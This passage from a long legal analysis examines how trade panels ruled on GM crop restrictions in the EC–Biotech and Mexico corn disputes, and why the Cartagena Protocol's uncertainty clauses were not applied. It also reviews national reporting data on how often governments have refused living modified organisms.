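Governments have had several chances to settle the matter by agreement. The WTO set up a committee on trade and the environment in 1995 and put environmental treaties first on its list. Its 1996 report contained only very general recommendations, and Rivera-Torres saw little progress after that. In November 2001, ministers in Doha gave WTO members a mandate to negotiate how WTO rules relate to the "specific trade obligations" in environmental treaties. *International Trade Law* reports that members abandoned the talks in 2015, leaving the question to the tribunals.

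An agreement at Doha would have settled only part of the question. The mandate covered relations between countries that had joined the environmental treaty concerned, and it protected the WTO rights of those that had not. An agreement might therefore have decided Brazil's complaint but not that of Argentina, which had not joined the Protocol. It might not have covered the uncertainty clauses at all, because permission to refuse an organism is not obviously a "specific trade obligation". The Protocol's duties to assess seed and give reasons fit that description better.

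WTO members could adopt a formal interpretation of the SPS Agreement, which requires a three-quarters majority, or a waiver for decisions under the Protocol. Either could apply to both complaints. The large exporters would have strong reason to resist, and the WTO prefers to act by consensus. The Parties to the Protocol could more easily agree on what the recitals mean, and a tribunal would have to take that agreement into account when it interpreted the Protocol. But the agreement would not limit the WTO rights of Argentina or the United States.

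The International Court of Justice could rule on a dispute between two Parties if both accepted its jurisdiction. The judgment would bind only those two countries, and a WTO panel would not have to follow it in a later case. A WTO complaint by one Party against another is more likely, especially now that Brazil, a Party to the Protocol, is among the largest growers of GM crops. The panel would probably try to avoid deciding which treaty prevails by finding that the importing country could have obeyed both.

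## What trade panels decided on GM crop restrictions

Two trade panels have ruled on GM crop restrictions imposed by governments that belong to the Protocol, and both governments lost. In *EC–Biotech*, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European Union at the WTO. In the second case, the United States challenged Mexico under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020. None of the complaining countries belonged to the Protocol, so both disputes resembled Argentina's complaint about the banned maize more than Brazil's.

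### The European moratorium

The EU approved several GM crops in the 1990s. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No law suspended the approval procedure. Companies kept applying and officials kept sending them questions, but no application was approved.

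The three exporting countries began their complaint in May 2003. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), a note for the United Nations trade and development body, explains that they challenged the halt in approvals, the delays to particular applications, and the bans that some member states had placed on crops the EU had already approved, but not the European legislation itself. The EU denied that any general moratorium existed. It also argued that a WTO member could not challenge a mere practice with no formal or informal decision behind it.

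The Third World Network's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* (2006) reports that the panel found the EC had a de facto moratorium on approving biotech products from June 1999 to 29 August 2003, the day the WTO set up the panel. The case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that the panel's report came out in September 2006 and that WTO members adopted it on 21 November. Nobody appealed, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the panel's reasoning.

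The panel found that the moratorium broke a procedural rule in Article 8 and Annex C of the SPS Agreement, which requires governments to begin and complete approval procedures "without undue delay". It treated the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a health measure in its own right. The duties to have sufficient scientific evidence and a risk assessment therefore did not apply, and the complaining countries lost their claims on those points.

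The panel read "undue delay" as an unjustifiable loss of time. The reason for a delay matters more than its length, and a government may take the time it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its health requirements. The panel considered two possible justifications for the European halt.

The EU gave two reasons for its delay in deciding on GM crops. The first was that existing European law was inadequate and better rules were on the way. The panel said the EU could have attached the missing requirements, such as labelling, as conditions to individual approvals. The second was that the science was still developing, so caution was needed. The panel accepted that a government may apply a cautious approach while it examines a product, but only within limits, because otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline" of finishing on time. It added that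 a government can reach a decision even when evidence is insufficient. The government can refuse provisionally under Article 5.7, or approve with conditions.

The last point is close to Article 10(6) of the Protocol, under which a lack of certainty "shall not prevent" a decision. The panel reached much the same conclusion from WTO law, and it counted against the importing side. The uncertainty clauses protect decisions, and a moratorium is a refusal to make one. The United States made this argument in the case, submitting that the Protocol does not require or even condone moratoria on decision-making, according to the WTO's panel report, *European Communities* (2006).

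The EU had a better argument about individual applications. It pointed out that the Protocol's 270-day period excludes time an authority spends waiting for information, and that Article 12 lets a government revisit a decision when new scientific information appears. It claimed that its delays had similar causes. The panel examined the applications one by one and found undue delay in 24 of 27. One of the exceptions was a transgenic potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. That delay was lawful because the complaining countries had not shown that it was unjustified.

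The panel said that a government must act as quickly as one could expect "in the circumstances". This flexibility could help an understaffed ministry, and Oliva and Zarrilli think it is critical for developing countries. But a ministry that delays has to be able to point to a question about a particular organism that it was trying to answer. The panel did not accept the EU's general wish to wait for better science as a reason for delay.

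Dorn (2007), in *The Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms*, calls the outcome a win for the EU, partly because the panel upheld only two of the American claims, both about delay. He leaves out the national bans, on which the complaining countries also won.

### Why the national bans failed

Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg together maintained nine bans on varieties of maize and oilseed rape. A safeguard clause in European law let a member state provisionally restrict an approved GM crop if it had good reason to think the crop dangerous. The EU defended the bans as provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. If the panel rejected that defence, the EU wanted it to read the ordinary rules on scientific evidence in a precautionary way.

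European scientific committees had assessed each crop before it went on sale and found no reason to expect harm. After the bans, they reviewed the evidence the member states had sent and reached the same conclusion. The EU's own approvals therefore became the main evidence against its members' bans, and its trade lawyers had to cast doubt on assessments that others in the European Commission had accepted.

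Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires a ban to have a risk assessment that reasonably supports it. The panel did not think the studies and arguments from the six member states evaluated the risk as Annex A requires. The European committees had produced proper assessments, but those favoured approval and could not support a ban. The member states could have relied on a minority scientific view, but they had not produced an assessment explaining how and why they judged the risks differently.

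The defence under Article 5.7 failed on the first condition, that the scientific evidence be insufficient, because the committees had already carried out adequate assessments. The panel did not need to decide whether the member states had sought more information or reviewed their bans in time.

The EU had argued that whether evidence was sufficient should depend on the legislator's concerns, so evidence that was enough for one government might not be enough for a more cautious one. The panel rejected this argument. The Appellate Body was less strict two years later in *Continued Suspension*, so a member state would have a somewhat better chance of defending a restriction today, but it would still need research that the committees had not already considered and judged inadequate.

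Critics think the panel could have given more weight to the shortcomings in the European assessments. Before imposing their bans, some governments had seriously re-examined the science, including methods that newer work had called into question. The complaint is fair, but it was hard to give a government the benefit of the doubt in this case, because the panel would have had to uphold the bans against the conclusions of the defendant's own regulators.

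The Protocol might have helped the member states here because Article 10(6) can apply even after an adequate assessment. The EU also cited the Annex III rule on how assessors should treat missing knowledge. These provisions could matter only if the panel could use the Protocol.

### Why the panel did not apply the Protocol

According to the panel report, the EU argued that the Protocol and the WTO agreements were complementary, and that the Protocol's provisions on precaution and risk assessment should inform the interpretation of the SPS Agreement. When the panel asked which provisions it meant, the EU's list included Articles 10, 11 and 15 and Annex III. Dorn describes a more ambitious argument that relied on both uncertainty clauses and on the rule that the later treaty prevails.

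This was an argument about interpretation, so it depended on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention. As the WTO report sets it out, the panel reasoned as follows:

1. WTO law tells panels to interpret its agreements by the customary rules of interpretation, which Article 31 partly records.
2. Article 31(3)(c) obliges an interpreter to consider other relevant rules of international law, provided that they are "applicable in the relations between the parties".
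3. A treaty such as the Protocol is a rule of international law. On this the panel agreed with the EU.
4. "The parties" means all the states bound by the treaty under interpretation. The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state bound by a treaty, and where its drafters meant something else they wrote "parties to a dispute" or "one or more parties". For the SPS Agreement, the parties are therefore all the members of the WTO.
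5. The Protocol did not bind all of them. The United States had not signed it, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it.
6. The panel therefore had no duty to take the Protocol into account.

The panel supported the fourth step with an argument about consent. It read Article 31(3)(c) as obliging interpreters to take outside rules into account. If a treaty's text allows more than one reading, an interpreter acting in good faith has to choose the one that fits better with those rules. An outside treaty could therefore decide a case, and the panel could not see why a sovereign state would agree to let its treaty rights depend on rules it had chosen not to accept.

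The EU argued that the complaining countries had accepted the Protocol in some weaker sense. It noted that the United States posted information on the Biosafety Clearing-House, and that a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose. The panel was not persuaded by either point, reasoning that sharing information does not make a treaty binding and that the purpose of a treaty is not a "rule" of international law. For similar reasons, it set aside the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States had signed in 1993 but never ratified.

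The panel accepted that it could still consult a treaty that did not bind everyone if it helped show the ordinary meaning of a word, much as a dictionary would. The Appellate Body had done this in *US–Shrimp* (1998), when it used environmental conventions, including some the United States had not joined, to decide that "exhaustible natural resources" covers living creatures. But this use is optional, and after considering the provisions the EU listed, the panel did not find it necessary or appropriate to rely on them. It wrote that the EU had not explained how they bore on the WTO agreements.

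### Criticism and defence of that reasoning

None of the three complaining countries belonged to the Protocol, so the panel would have excluded it even if "the parties" meant only the parties to the dispute. The panel said it would have rejected the European argument even without its own broader reading of the phrase. Most of the criticism is about that broader reading, which the panel did not need to decide the issue.

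That rule leaves interpreters very few treaties to consider. The WTO's members include Taiwan, which cannot join most United Nations treaties, so almost no environmental agreement will ever bind all of them. As more countries join the WTO, even fewer outside treaties count. The International Law Commission's study group, which finished its work the same year, thought that shared membership made an outside treaty more relevant but did not require it.

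The textual argument is also weaker than the panel suggested. Any state in a WTO dispute is a party to the WTO agreements, so the definition of "party" fits both readings. The drafters also wrote "applicable in the relations between the parties" rather than "binding on all the parties", and their phrase could equally describe relations between only the states before a tribunal.

The SPS Agreement itself provides grounds for challenging the point about consent. Article 3.1 requires members to base their measures on international standards, including standards they may have opposed or had no part in writing. WTO members have therefore already agreed to let some outside norms affect their duties. A defender of the panel can answer that members agreed to this expressly in the treaty, for standards from the kinds of bodies it names, but made no such agreement about the Protocol.

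Consistency is the best argument for the panel's rule. If the Protocol counted only in disputes between its Parties, "sufficient scientific evidence" could mean one thing when Brazil, a Party, complains about a maize ban and another when Argentina, a non-Party, complains about the same ban. The WTO agreements give every member the same rights. Critics reply that taking a treaty into account is only one part of interpretation and would rarely change the result. This is true, but it also means that a defendant would gain less from a rule that let the Protocol count in more disputes.

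Early reactions to the ruling were divided. *New Jewels Buried in 1000+ Pages GMO report* (2006), a post on a blog for trade lawyers, praised the panel for being the first to define directly which rules Article 31(3)(c) covers. *WTO and MEAs* (2007), a later post on the same blog, found the ruling ambivalent. The post welcomed the ruling's statement that a treaty like the Protocol is a rule of international law, since panels had usually disregarded such treaties or used them only to explain individual terms.

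On balance the panel was right to leave the Protocol out of this case, but its general rule deserves less weight. WTO panels do not have to follow earlier panels, and the Appellate Body never endorsed this one. In a 2011 ruling on aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body called for a "delicate balance" between a state's other obligations and the consistent interpretation of WTO law for all members, but it did not settle what "the parties" means.

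### The precautionary principle

The EU argued that precaution had "by now" become a general principle of international law. Such a principle binds all states, not just those that join a treaty, so it would apply to the United States whether or not it had joined the Protocol. As evidence, the EU cited the 1982 World Charter for Nature, the Rio Declaration, the climate and biodiversity conventions and the Protocol, as well as legislation in Australia, Switzerland and New Zealand and decisions of India's Supreme Court.

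The United States replied that precaution had no single agreed formulation. It argued that precaution could not be a rule because it gave states no clear guide to what to do, and because states could not follow it out of legal obligation if they could not say what it was. Canada accepted that Article 5.7 and other parts of the SPS Agreement already reflect precaution, but argued that the principle could not justify measures that broke the Agreement's express rules.

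The *EC–Biotech* panel declined to rule on whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law, saying it could decide every claim without doing so. In *EC–Hormones*, eight years earlier, the Appellate Body had called it unnecessary and "probably imprudent" to rule on the question. The panel found the debate still open. No international court had recognised the principle as general law, and most of the treaties that applied it were environmental ones. Its content remained unclear, and scholars disagreed about its status.

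The panel was cautious in excluding both the Protocol and the precautionary principle, but critics objected that it had judged a dispute about GM crops without the main instruments that governments had negotiated on the subject, and risked seeming to take the exporters' side. A ruling for the EU on this point would probably have changed little in law, however, because the Appellate Body had already held in *EC–Hormones* that, without a clear textual directive, precaution does not override the provisions of the SPS Agreement.

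In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. Because a trend falls short of an established rule, a state that refuses an LMO today still cannot assume that a trade panel will treat precaution as binding on an exporting country that has not joined the Protocol.

### Mexico's corn decree

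Farmers first domesticated corn in Mexico, which still grows dozens of native varieties. Mexico is also the largest foreign market for American corn, most of it GM and used as animal feed. In February 2023, Mexico's president issued a decree that banned GM corn in dough and tortillas and directed the gradual replacement of GM corn in animal feed and in industrial uses for human consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-Mexico Genetically Engineered Corn Dispute* (2024).

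The United States requested a panel in August 2023, with claims under the USMCA's chapters on health measures and on market access for goods. Mexico defended the decree as protecting native corn, biodiversity, farming communities, food traditions and people's diet. Mexicans eat far more corn than Americans do, much of it as lightly processed dough, so Mexico argued that assessments made for other diets could understate their exposure to GM corn and to residues of the herbicide glyphosate. It also feared that imported kernels would end up in fields and cross with native corn. Mexico also invoked the USMCA's exceptions for public morals, the conservation of natural resources and the rights of Indigenous peoples.

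The USMCA panel ruled on 20 December 2024 that both parts of the decree were health measures, which brought them under the treaty's rules on scientific evidence. According to the panel's report, *Mexico — Measures Concerning Genetically Engineered Corn* (2024), Mexico had based them neither on relevant international standards nor on an assessment of the risk "as appropriate to the circumstances". Mexico had gathered many studies on possible harm from GM corn and glyphosate, but before imposing the ban it had not evaluated how likely that harm was for a person who eats tortillas every day. The exposure argument was a good reason to carry out that evaluation.

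The United States won all seven of its claims against Mexico's restrictions on biotech corn, according to the US trade representative's statement *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. Among other things, the USMCA panel found that the measures went further than necessary to protect health, were not based on scientific principles and restricted trade more than Mexico's chosen level of protection required.

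The decree's ban on GM corn in tortillas was also poorly suited to one of its aims, keeping imported kernels out of fields. Millions of tonnes of GM corn still arrive as feed, and feed kernels that fall from trucks grow just as well as those meant for food. The instruction to replace feed corn would have dealt with this, but only gradually.

### Why the Protocol could not save the decree

Mexico is a Party to the Protocol, but the panel decided the case on the provisions of the USMCA. *Mexico's Responses* (Government of Mexico, 2024) shows that the panel asked both governments which of the customary rules of interpretation, as reflected in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention, they considered relevant. Those rules include Article 31(3)(c), which the EU had used to try to bring in the Protocol. Article 31(3)(c) would not have helped Mexico on either reading of "the parties", because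 Mexico is the only USMCA country that is a Party to the Protocol, so the Protocol does not apply in relations between Mexico and the United States.

The USMCA also lists environmental treaties that can take priority over it in some circumstances. The list includes the convention on trade in endangered species and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but not the Cartagena Protocol.

Even the Protocol's text gave Mexico limited support. Article 11(8) covers living kernels but not dough or tortillas, and it concerns only trade between Parties. Because the United States is not a Party, Mexico would have had to argue under Article 24 that American grain should be treated the same way.

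Mexico lost under trade law mainly because it had not done a risk assessment. The Protocol does not always require one for grain, so an importing state that did only the minimum the Protocol requires could lose a trade dispute for the same reason.

Article 9.6 of the USMCA allows a government to adopt a provisional measure where scientific evidence is insufficient, but the government must then seek more information, complete a risk assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period. The duty to complete the assessment is more explicit than in the SPS Agreement. Because a precautionary argument under the USMCA only postpones the risk assessment, a permanent objection to a whole class of crops does not fit easily under Article 9.6.

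### What Mexico did after the ruling

During the case, the panel asked whether Mexico could modify the decree to avoid harming American rights under the treaty. Mexico declared the challenged provisions without effect on 5 February 2025, about six weeks after losing. The USTR welcomed the step and valued 2024 American corn exports to Mexico at $5.6 billion.

Mexico kept its policy against planting GM corn, which the United States had not challenged. The 2023 decree told the authorities not to permit planting, and in March 2025 Mexico wrote a ban into its constitution. The amendment describes corn as an element of national identity and requires that it be grown free of transgenic modification. Other uses of GM corn must be evaluated to show that they do not threaten biosafety, health or the country's biological and cultural heritage. This requirement is closer to what the panel wanted because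 it makes restrictions on food and feed depend on an evaluation.

The planting ban costs American exporters little, since they sell Mexico grain and not GM seed. It also has a firmer basis in the Protocol than the tortilla ban had, because seed is alive, farmers would release it into the environment, and native maize grows nearby.

The EU settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, and in 2015 it allowed member states to restrict the cultivation of approved GM crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects. A government that relies on these reasons does not have to dispute the European safety assessment, as the six member states had tried and failed to do. *EC–Biotech* left some room for this approach, because the panel accepted that a single restriction can serve both health and other purposes, and that the SPS Agreement governs only the health part. The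 other part must still comply with the WTO's general trade rules.

### Refusals that neither panel had to judge

In both disputes, the defendant's own regulators had already cleared GM crops of the kind it restricted. The European committees had assessed the maize and oilseed rape, and Mexico's health authority had authorised many varieties of GM corn as food. This made it very hard for either defendant to argue that nobody knew enough to assess the risk.

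An authority that relies on Article 10(6), like the one that refused the sunflower seed after its assessment left a specific question open, would normally be in a different position. Neither panel considered such a case. They also did not interpret the uncertainty clauses, because a trade panel rules only on breaches of its own treaty.

The rulings bear on different kinds of refusal in different ways:

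| What the importing state does | What the rulings imply under trade law | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stops deciding on all applications until the science improves | Undue delay | How long an authority may spend on one difficult organism |
| Bans a crop that its own regulators have assessed and cleared | Unlawful without an assessment that supports the ban | How much new evidence would reopen the question |
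| Restricts GM grain for food without any risk assessment | Unlawful as a permanent measure | Whether a provisional ban with active research would survive |
| Refuses new seed after an assessment that ends in "unknown" | No ruling | Whether Article 5.7 or Article 5.1 would protect the refusal |

The panel in *EC–Biotech* left open whether a panel could use an outside treaty, such as the Protocol, when the treaty binds every country in the dispute but not every WTO member. It described a dispute in which all those countries ask for the treaty to be used. An importing country defending its maize ban against Brazil's complaint might try to rely on this open question, but Brazil would have good reason to object. The importing country would then have to persuade a new panel to go further than the first one was willing to consider.

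A government might do better to use the Protocol as evidence of what disputed terms mean. This argument does not depend on who has joined the Protocol, so a government could use it even against the United States and Argentina, which have not. The EU gave the panel a list of articles, but the panel thought it had not explained their relevance. A government could instead connect one provision to one disputed term. For example, the Protocol allows 270 days for examining an LMO, with a pause for missing information. A government could offer this as evidence of what most countries regard as a normal examination time, and so of when a delay becomes "undue". The Protocol now has 173 Parties, which makes it better evidence of this than it was when the panel was set up in August 2003, two weeks before the treaty took effect.

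Mexico's planting ban is broader than a refusal under Article 10(6), although it may look like the nearest thing to an untested one. The clause concerns a decision on "the living modified organism in question", and Annex III requires case-by-case risk assessment. Mexico's constitution excludes every transgenic corn plant, including those not yet designed. Mexico could defend the ban more easily under Article 2(4) of the Protocol, which allows stricter protection, but it would then have to respect its other treaty obligations, including those under the USMCA.

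## How often the clauses have been used

Neither trade panel had to judge a government that refused an LMO because its assessors did not know enough about it. Governments may refuse LMOs for this reason regularly or almost never. There is no known official count of how often they have used the uncertainty clauses. The available figures cover how many governments received notifications, how many made decisions, and how many prohibited an import.

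What should count as a use is also unclear. An authority may cite Article 10(6) in its reasons for a refusal, or it may refuse because it knows too little about the possible harm and cite only its own statute. The power to prohibit comes from Article 10(3), so an official has little reason to mention Article 10(6) until an exporter objects that the science is incomplete. A count of citations would miss refusals that the clause protects but that do not mention it.

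### What governments report

Parties send national reports on the Protocol to the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), using a standard questionnaire. The current form is the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth National Report on the Implementation of the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). For organisms meant for release, a government gives the percentage of its decisions that fall into each category. It also indicates whether it supplied reasons for any prohibition, but does not have to report what they were.

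The form mentions uncertainty only in two free-text boxes, one for organisms meant for release and one for grain, where a government can describe its "measures in case of lack of scientific certainty" and add anything else about the procedure. For grain, the form has a question about the number of decisions but none about prohibitions, so refusals under Article 11(8) are even harder to count than those under Article 10(6).

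Governments have mostly used the boxes for matters other than the clauses. In the second round of reports, which closed at the end of 2011, 120 Parties wrote something in the box on organisms for release. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Notification Requirements (Article 8)* (2012), most described their laws and institutions, and some added how many applications they had received and what they had decided. The fullest summary of that round, the CBD Secretariat's *Monitoring and Reporting (Article 33)* (2012), mentions that some Asian Parties reported a lack of scientific certainty about harm from LMOs, but it does not link this to any particular refusal or attribute any decision to either clause. However, the summary condenses the 120 answers into two paragraphs, so it could easily have left out a refusal based on the clause.

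The latest evaluation of the Protocol was not designed to measure how often the clauses have been used. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists its indicators, which include the share of Parties that have biosafety laws, qualified staff and published records, and the share that carry out risk assessments. None of the indicators uses the answers about notifications, import decisions or uncertainty, so how often a government refuses imports would not affect its results. Delegates approved a text on the evaluation in August 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

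### Notifications, decisions and prohibitions

Most Parties have had few occasions to decide on an import, because a state can refuse an organism only if someone wants to send it one. Of the 161 Parties at the end of 2011, 143 had submitted a second report. Forty of them had at some time received a notification or application to import a living modified organism (LMO) for release, and 35 had taken a decision. Of those 35, 26 had approved at least one organism and nine had approved none. During the reporting period, 103 of the 138 Parties that answered had received no applications.

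Twenty-three Parties also broke down their decisions by type. The figures below come from the CBD Secretariat's summary.

| Type of decision | Parties that had used it (of 23) | Parties for which it made up every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without conditions | 4 | 1 |
| Approval with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Prohibition | 9 | 3 |
| Request for more information | 16 | 5 |
| Extension of the deadline | 5 | 0 |

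The table counts each government once, so one that refused a single application counts as much as one that refused fifty. The nine Parties with prohibitions may not all have used the clause, since a government may also refuse because it has found a clear risk or because its law bans a whole class of organisms.

More Parties had asked for information than had taken any other kind of decision. This would be expected if authorities often know too little but prefer to ask before they refuse. It also suggests that some refusals are missing from the figures, because if a company decides that the trials needed to provide the information are not worth the money, the organism stays out without a prohibition.

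Costa Rica's fourth report shows how an authority can handle doubtful cases without refusing any of them. The country had received six notifications, all apparently for cotton. It authorised two cotton lines with conditions, asked for more data on three others, and extended the deadline on the last, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Detailed supporting information for the review of consistency* (2024). Article 10(3) allows these three decisions and a fourth, prohibition, which Costa Rica did not use.

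The numbers were lower in the fourth round of reports. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020) compared the second and fourth reports of up to 94 Parties that had filed both by January 2020. In the fourth reports, 19 Parties had received a notification and 15 had taken a decision. Of those 15, seven reported approvals with conditions, two approvals without conditions, and two a prohibition.

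Governments could count any notification they had ever received in the second round, but only those from the reporting period in the fourth, so the lower figure in the fourth round does not show that the procedure was falling out of use. The CBD Secretariat warns that this difference may explain some of the change, and the regional figures fit that explanation fairly well. The share of Parties with a notification fell by 44 percentage points among Western European and similar states, where many governments had dealt with applications earlier, and did not change in Africa or in Asia and the Pacific.

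By March 2024 the number of fourth reports had risen to 145, and the CBD Secretariat's *Review of consistency of information* (2024) compared these reports with the records in the Biosafety Clearing-House. Twenty-one Parties reported that they had approved LMOs for import and release, and three reported that they had prohibited one.

| | Second reports, to end of 2011 | Fourth reports compared in 2020 | Fourth reports reviewed in 2024 |
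|---|---|---|---|
| Reports covered | 143 | Up to 94 | 145 |
| Parties that had received a notification | 40 | 19 | Not given |
| Parties that had decided | 35 | 15 | 21 reported approvals |
| Parties that reported a prohibition | 9 of the 23 that gave a breakdown | 2 of the 15 that had decided | 3 |

The two columns for the fourth round overlap, so their prohibitions cannot be added together. Calculating a refusal rate would require the number of applications and the number refused, and the reports include neither. The figures do indicate that prohibition is a minority outcome and that only a handful of governments reported one in the fourth round.

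Grain is traded in far larger volumes than seed, but not many more governments make decisions on it. In the second round, 40 Parties had taken a decision on LMOs for food, feed or processing. Of the 39 that reported how many organisms they had approved, 20 had approved more than ten and seven had approved none.

Some grain enters without any decision. Indonesia reported in the fourth round that it had imported maize and soybeans from the United States and Argentina since 2000. Exporters mix modified and unmodified grain, and the importers do not apply for a safety assessment because they regard the shipments as unmodified. Pakistan reported illegal imports of GM soybeans and canola from the United States, Brazil and Canada. Article 11(8) does not help in these cases because it only protects a government that makes a decision under uncertainty.

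### What is missing from the Biosafety Clearing-House

The Protocol requires importing states to post their decisions in the Clearing-House, but many do not, so not every refusal of seed can be found there. In the 2024 comparison, 18 of the 21 Parties that reported approvals had posted none for the period. Two had posted fewer than they reported, and only Eswatini's single record matched its report. None of the three Parties that reported a prohibition had posted it.

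Mexico had the largest quantifiable gap. It reported 86 permits for release into the environment (29 for experiments, 44 for pilot programmes and 13 for commercial planting), but the CBD Secretariat found one matching decision.

Not all of these decisions are missing. Some governments left a box unticked when they uploaded a decision, so it does not come up in a search for import decisions. At least one government filed approvals of limited releases under "any other decisions". New Zealand said that all its approvals were on the website, although its count was zero. Other governments may have reported domestic approvals that did not involve an import. According to the CBD Secretariat, some decisions do seem to be missing altogether, but the comparison cannot show how many.

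Records are somewhat better for LMOs intended for food, feed or processing. Excluding the EU's member states, which do not decide individually, 33 Parties reported decisions on the domestic use of these LMOs. Nineteen of them had posted none of their decisions, and 11 had posted a number consistent with their reports. The upload form did not then require governments to separate decisions on domestic use from decisions on imports, so even the matching numbers may not refer to the same decisions.

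Other parts of the database are similarly incomplete. Fifteen Parties reported in the second round that they had made the developing-country declaration on grain, but the Clearing-House held only two such declarations. In the fourth round, 15 Parties reported that they had become aware of LMOs accidentally crossing into their territory, but the 2024 review found no notification of such a release in the database.

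Governments also keep many of their reasons private. In the second round, 22 Parties reported whether they gave reasons when they prohibited an import or attached conditions to it. Thirteen always sent the reasons to both the notifier and the Clearing-House. Six had sent them only in some cases and only to the notifier, so an exporter may know why a government refused its seed when nobody else does. Two others had given reasons in some cases, and one had given none.

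Governments usually publish a risk assessment with the decisions they post to the Clearing-House. The CBD Secretariat's *Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* (2020) puts the ratio of risk assessment reports to decisions there at 96 per cent, including decisions on grain, for which the Protocol often does not require an assessment. This gives some support to the narrower reading of the clauses as a description of practice, since governments that publish decisions nearly always assess the organism first. But ministries with the staff to write an assessment are also more likely to have the staff to upload it. The database is therefore least likely to include refusals issued without an assessment by ministries that have no scientists.

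The Cartagena Protocol Compliance Committee's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) credits the committee's follow-up with making the Clearing-House database more complete and accurate. Most of that follow-up has concerned national laws, contact points and overdue reports. Seven Parties that claimed to have partial measures had still posted no adequate record of them. For now, finding no refusal under Article 10(6) in the Clearing-House would be weak evidence that no Party had issued one.

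### Individual refusals and their grounds

One refusal that did reach the Clearing-House came from Türkiye. On 26 March 2012, its Biosafety Board prohibited a maize from being used as animal feed. The maize combines two of Monsanto's insect-resistant lines, MON 863 and MON 810, and carries a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. The entry, the Biosafety Clearing-House's *13. Biosafety Board Meeting decision* (2015), links to a risk assessment but doesn't state the Board's reasons, which it leaves to an attached document.

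Türkiye filed the decision under Article 11 and also under Article 14(4), which lets a Party apply its domestic regulations to specific imports if it notifies the Clearing-House. So although Article 11(8) could have protected this ban, the Board was acting under Turkish law. Whether a lack of knowledge played any part depends on the Board's reasons. A prohibition may follow a risk assessment because the assessors found a risk, because they could not answer a question, or because the Board thought a risk was too high even though the assessors thought it was small.

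Another government reached a different conclusion about one of the two parent lines, MON 863. According to the CBD Secretariat, this Asian Party reported that five independent experts had re-examined a study of the line and confirmed that the maize did not harm rats' health. The two decisions do not contradict each other, because the combined plant is a different organism.

In 2018 Kenya rejected an application to release a gypsophila (baby's breath) modified to change its colour. It told the applicant why, but it did not post the decision or repeat the reasons in its national report. The same report describes two other applications, to release and market insect-resistant maize and cotton. In 2016 the authority allowed only trials to evaluate these crops further. These partial approvals look more like a response to missing information than the refusal does, because the trials were meant to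 gather more information.

The second reports describe several other refusals, which the CBD Secretariat recounts without naming the countries. An Asian Party turned down three maize varieties for poultry feed "based on risk assessments". A Latin American or Caribbean Party accepted one application for soybeans and rejected another. An African Party authorised a test of a crop modified for therapeutic purposes, then withdrew permission after an environmental impact assessment and ordered the plants destroyed. An EU member in Eastern Europe banned the growing of MON 810 maize and Amflora, a modified potato, through safeguard measures like those at issue in *EC–Biotech*.

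The order of events in the African case is notable because an impact assessment normally supplies the kind of new information that justifies changing a decision under Article 12. The summary does not indicate what the assessment found. If it found a danger, the uncertainty clause had no role, but if it found only that nobody could predict the effects, this would be a use of the clause in substance.

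| Refusal | What the government reported | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye, combined maize line for feed, 2012 | Decision under domestic regulations, with a risk assessment | Not stated in the entry |
| Kenya, gypsophila, 2018 | Reasons given to the applicant | Not published in the report |
| Asian Party, three maize varieties for feed | Refused on the basis of risk assessments | Another ground, unless the assessments ended in "unknown" |
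| Latin American or Caribbean Party, soybeans | One of two applications rejected | Not stated |
| African Party, therapeutic crop | Permission withdrawn after an impact assessment | Another ground, with the same reservation |
| EU member, maize and potato | Safeguard measures | Another ground: European law |

No refusal in the table is a documented use of Article 10(6) or 11(8), though several could turn out to be uses in substance if the governments published their reasons. The refusals are a small, unsystematic sample drawn from what governments chose to mention, so they cannot establish that no authority has ever cited the clauses.

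### Zambia's food aid and Peru's moratorium

Better-known refusals are often weaker evidence that the clauses have been used. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid that contained GM maize. The government argued that nobody had shown the maize to be safe for people who eat it as their staple food, and it feared that farmers would plant the kernels. Zambia refused because of uncertainty, but no state could have used the clauses then, because the Protocol did not take effect until September 2003. Even if the treaty had been in force, the wording of Article 11(8) would not have covered the shipment, because it came from a non-Party.

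Zambia's refusal shows that a government could act on scientific doubt without the clauses. Later, in the fourth reporting round, Zambia reported ten or more decisions on imports of LMOs for food, feed or processing, but not how many were approvals. Zimbabwe has guarded against the planting of imported grain by requiring that it be milled, instead of banning it. When food is short, it imports grain from countries that grow GM crops, and inspectors supervise the milling so that no living kernel reaches a field.

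Peru's case is closer to the purpose of the clauses. In 2011 it adopted a ten-year moratorium on importing LMOs for cultivation, later extended to 2035. Part of the aim was to gain time to study native plants and build up laboratories, so the law addresses a lack of knowledge about the receiving environment. A supporter of the right to refuse could fairly call this the kind of precaution the negotiators had in mind.

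Like Mexico's constitutional ban on planting GM corn, it is still weak evidence of use because it covers organisms that no assessor has examined. A government can also adopt a general ban for reasons that the clause does not cover, such as protecting organic exports or traditional farming.

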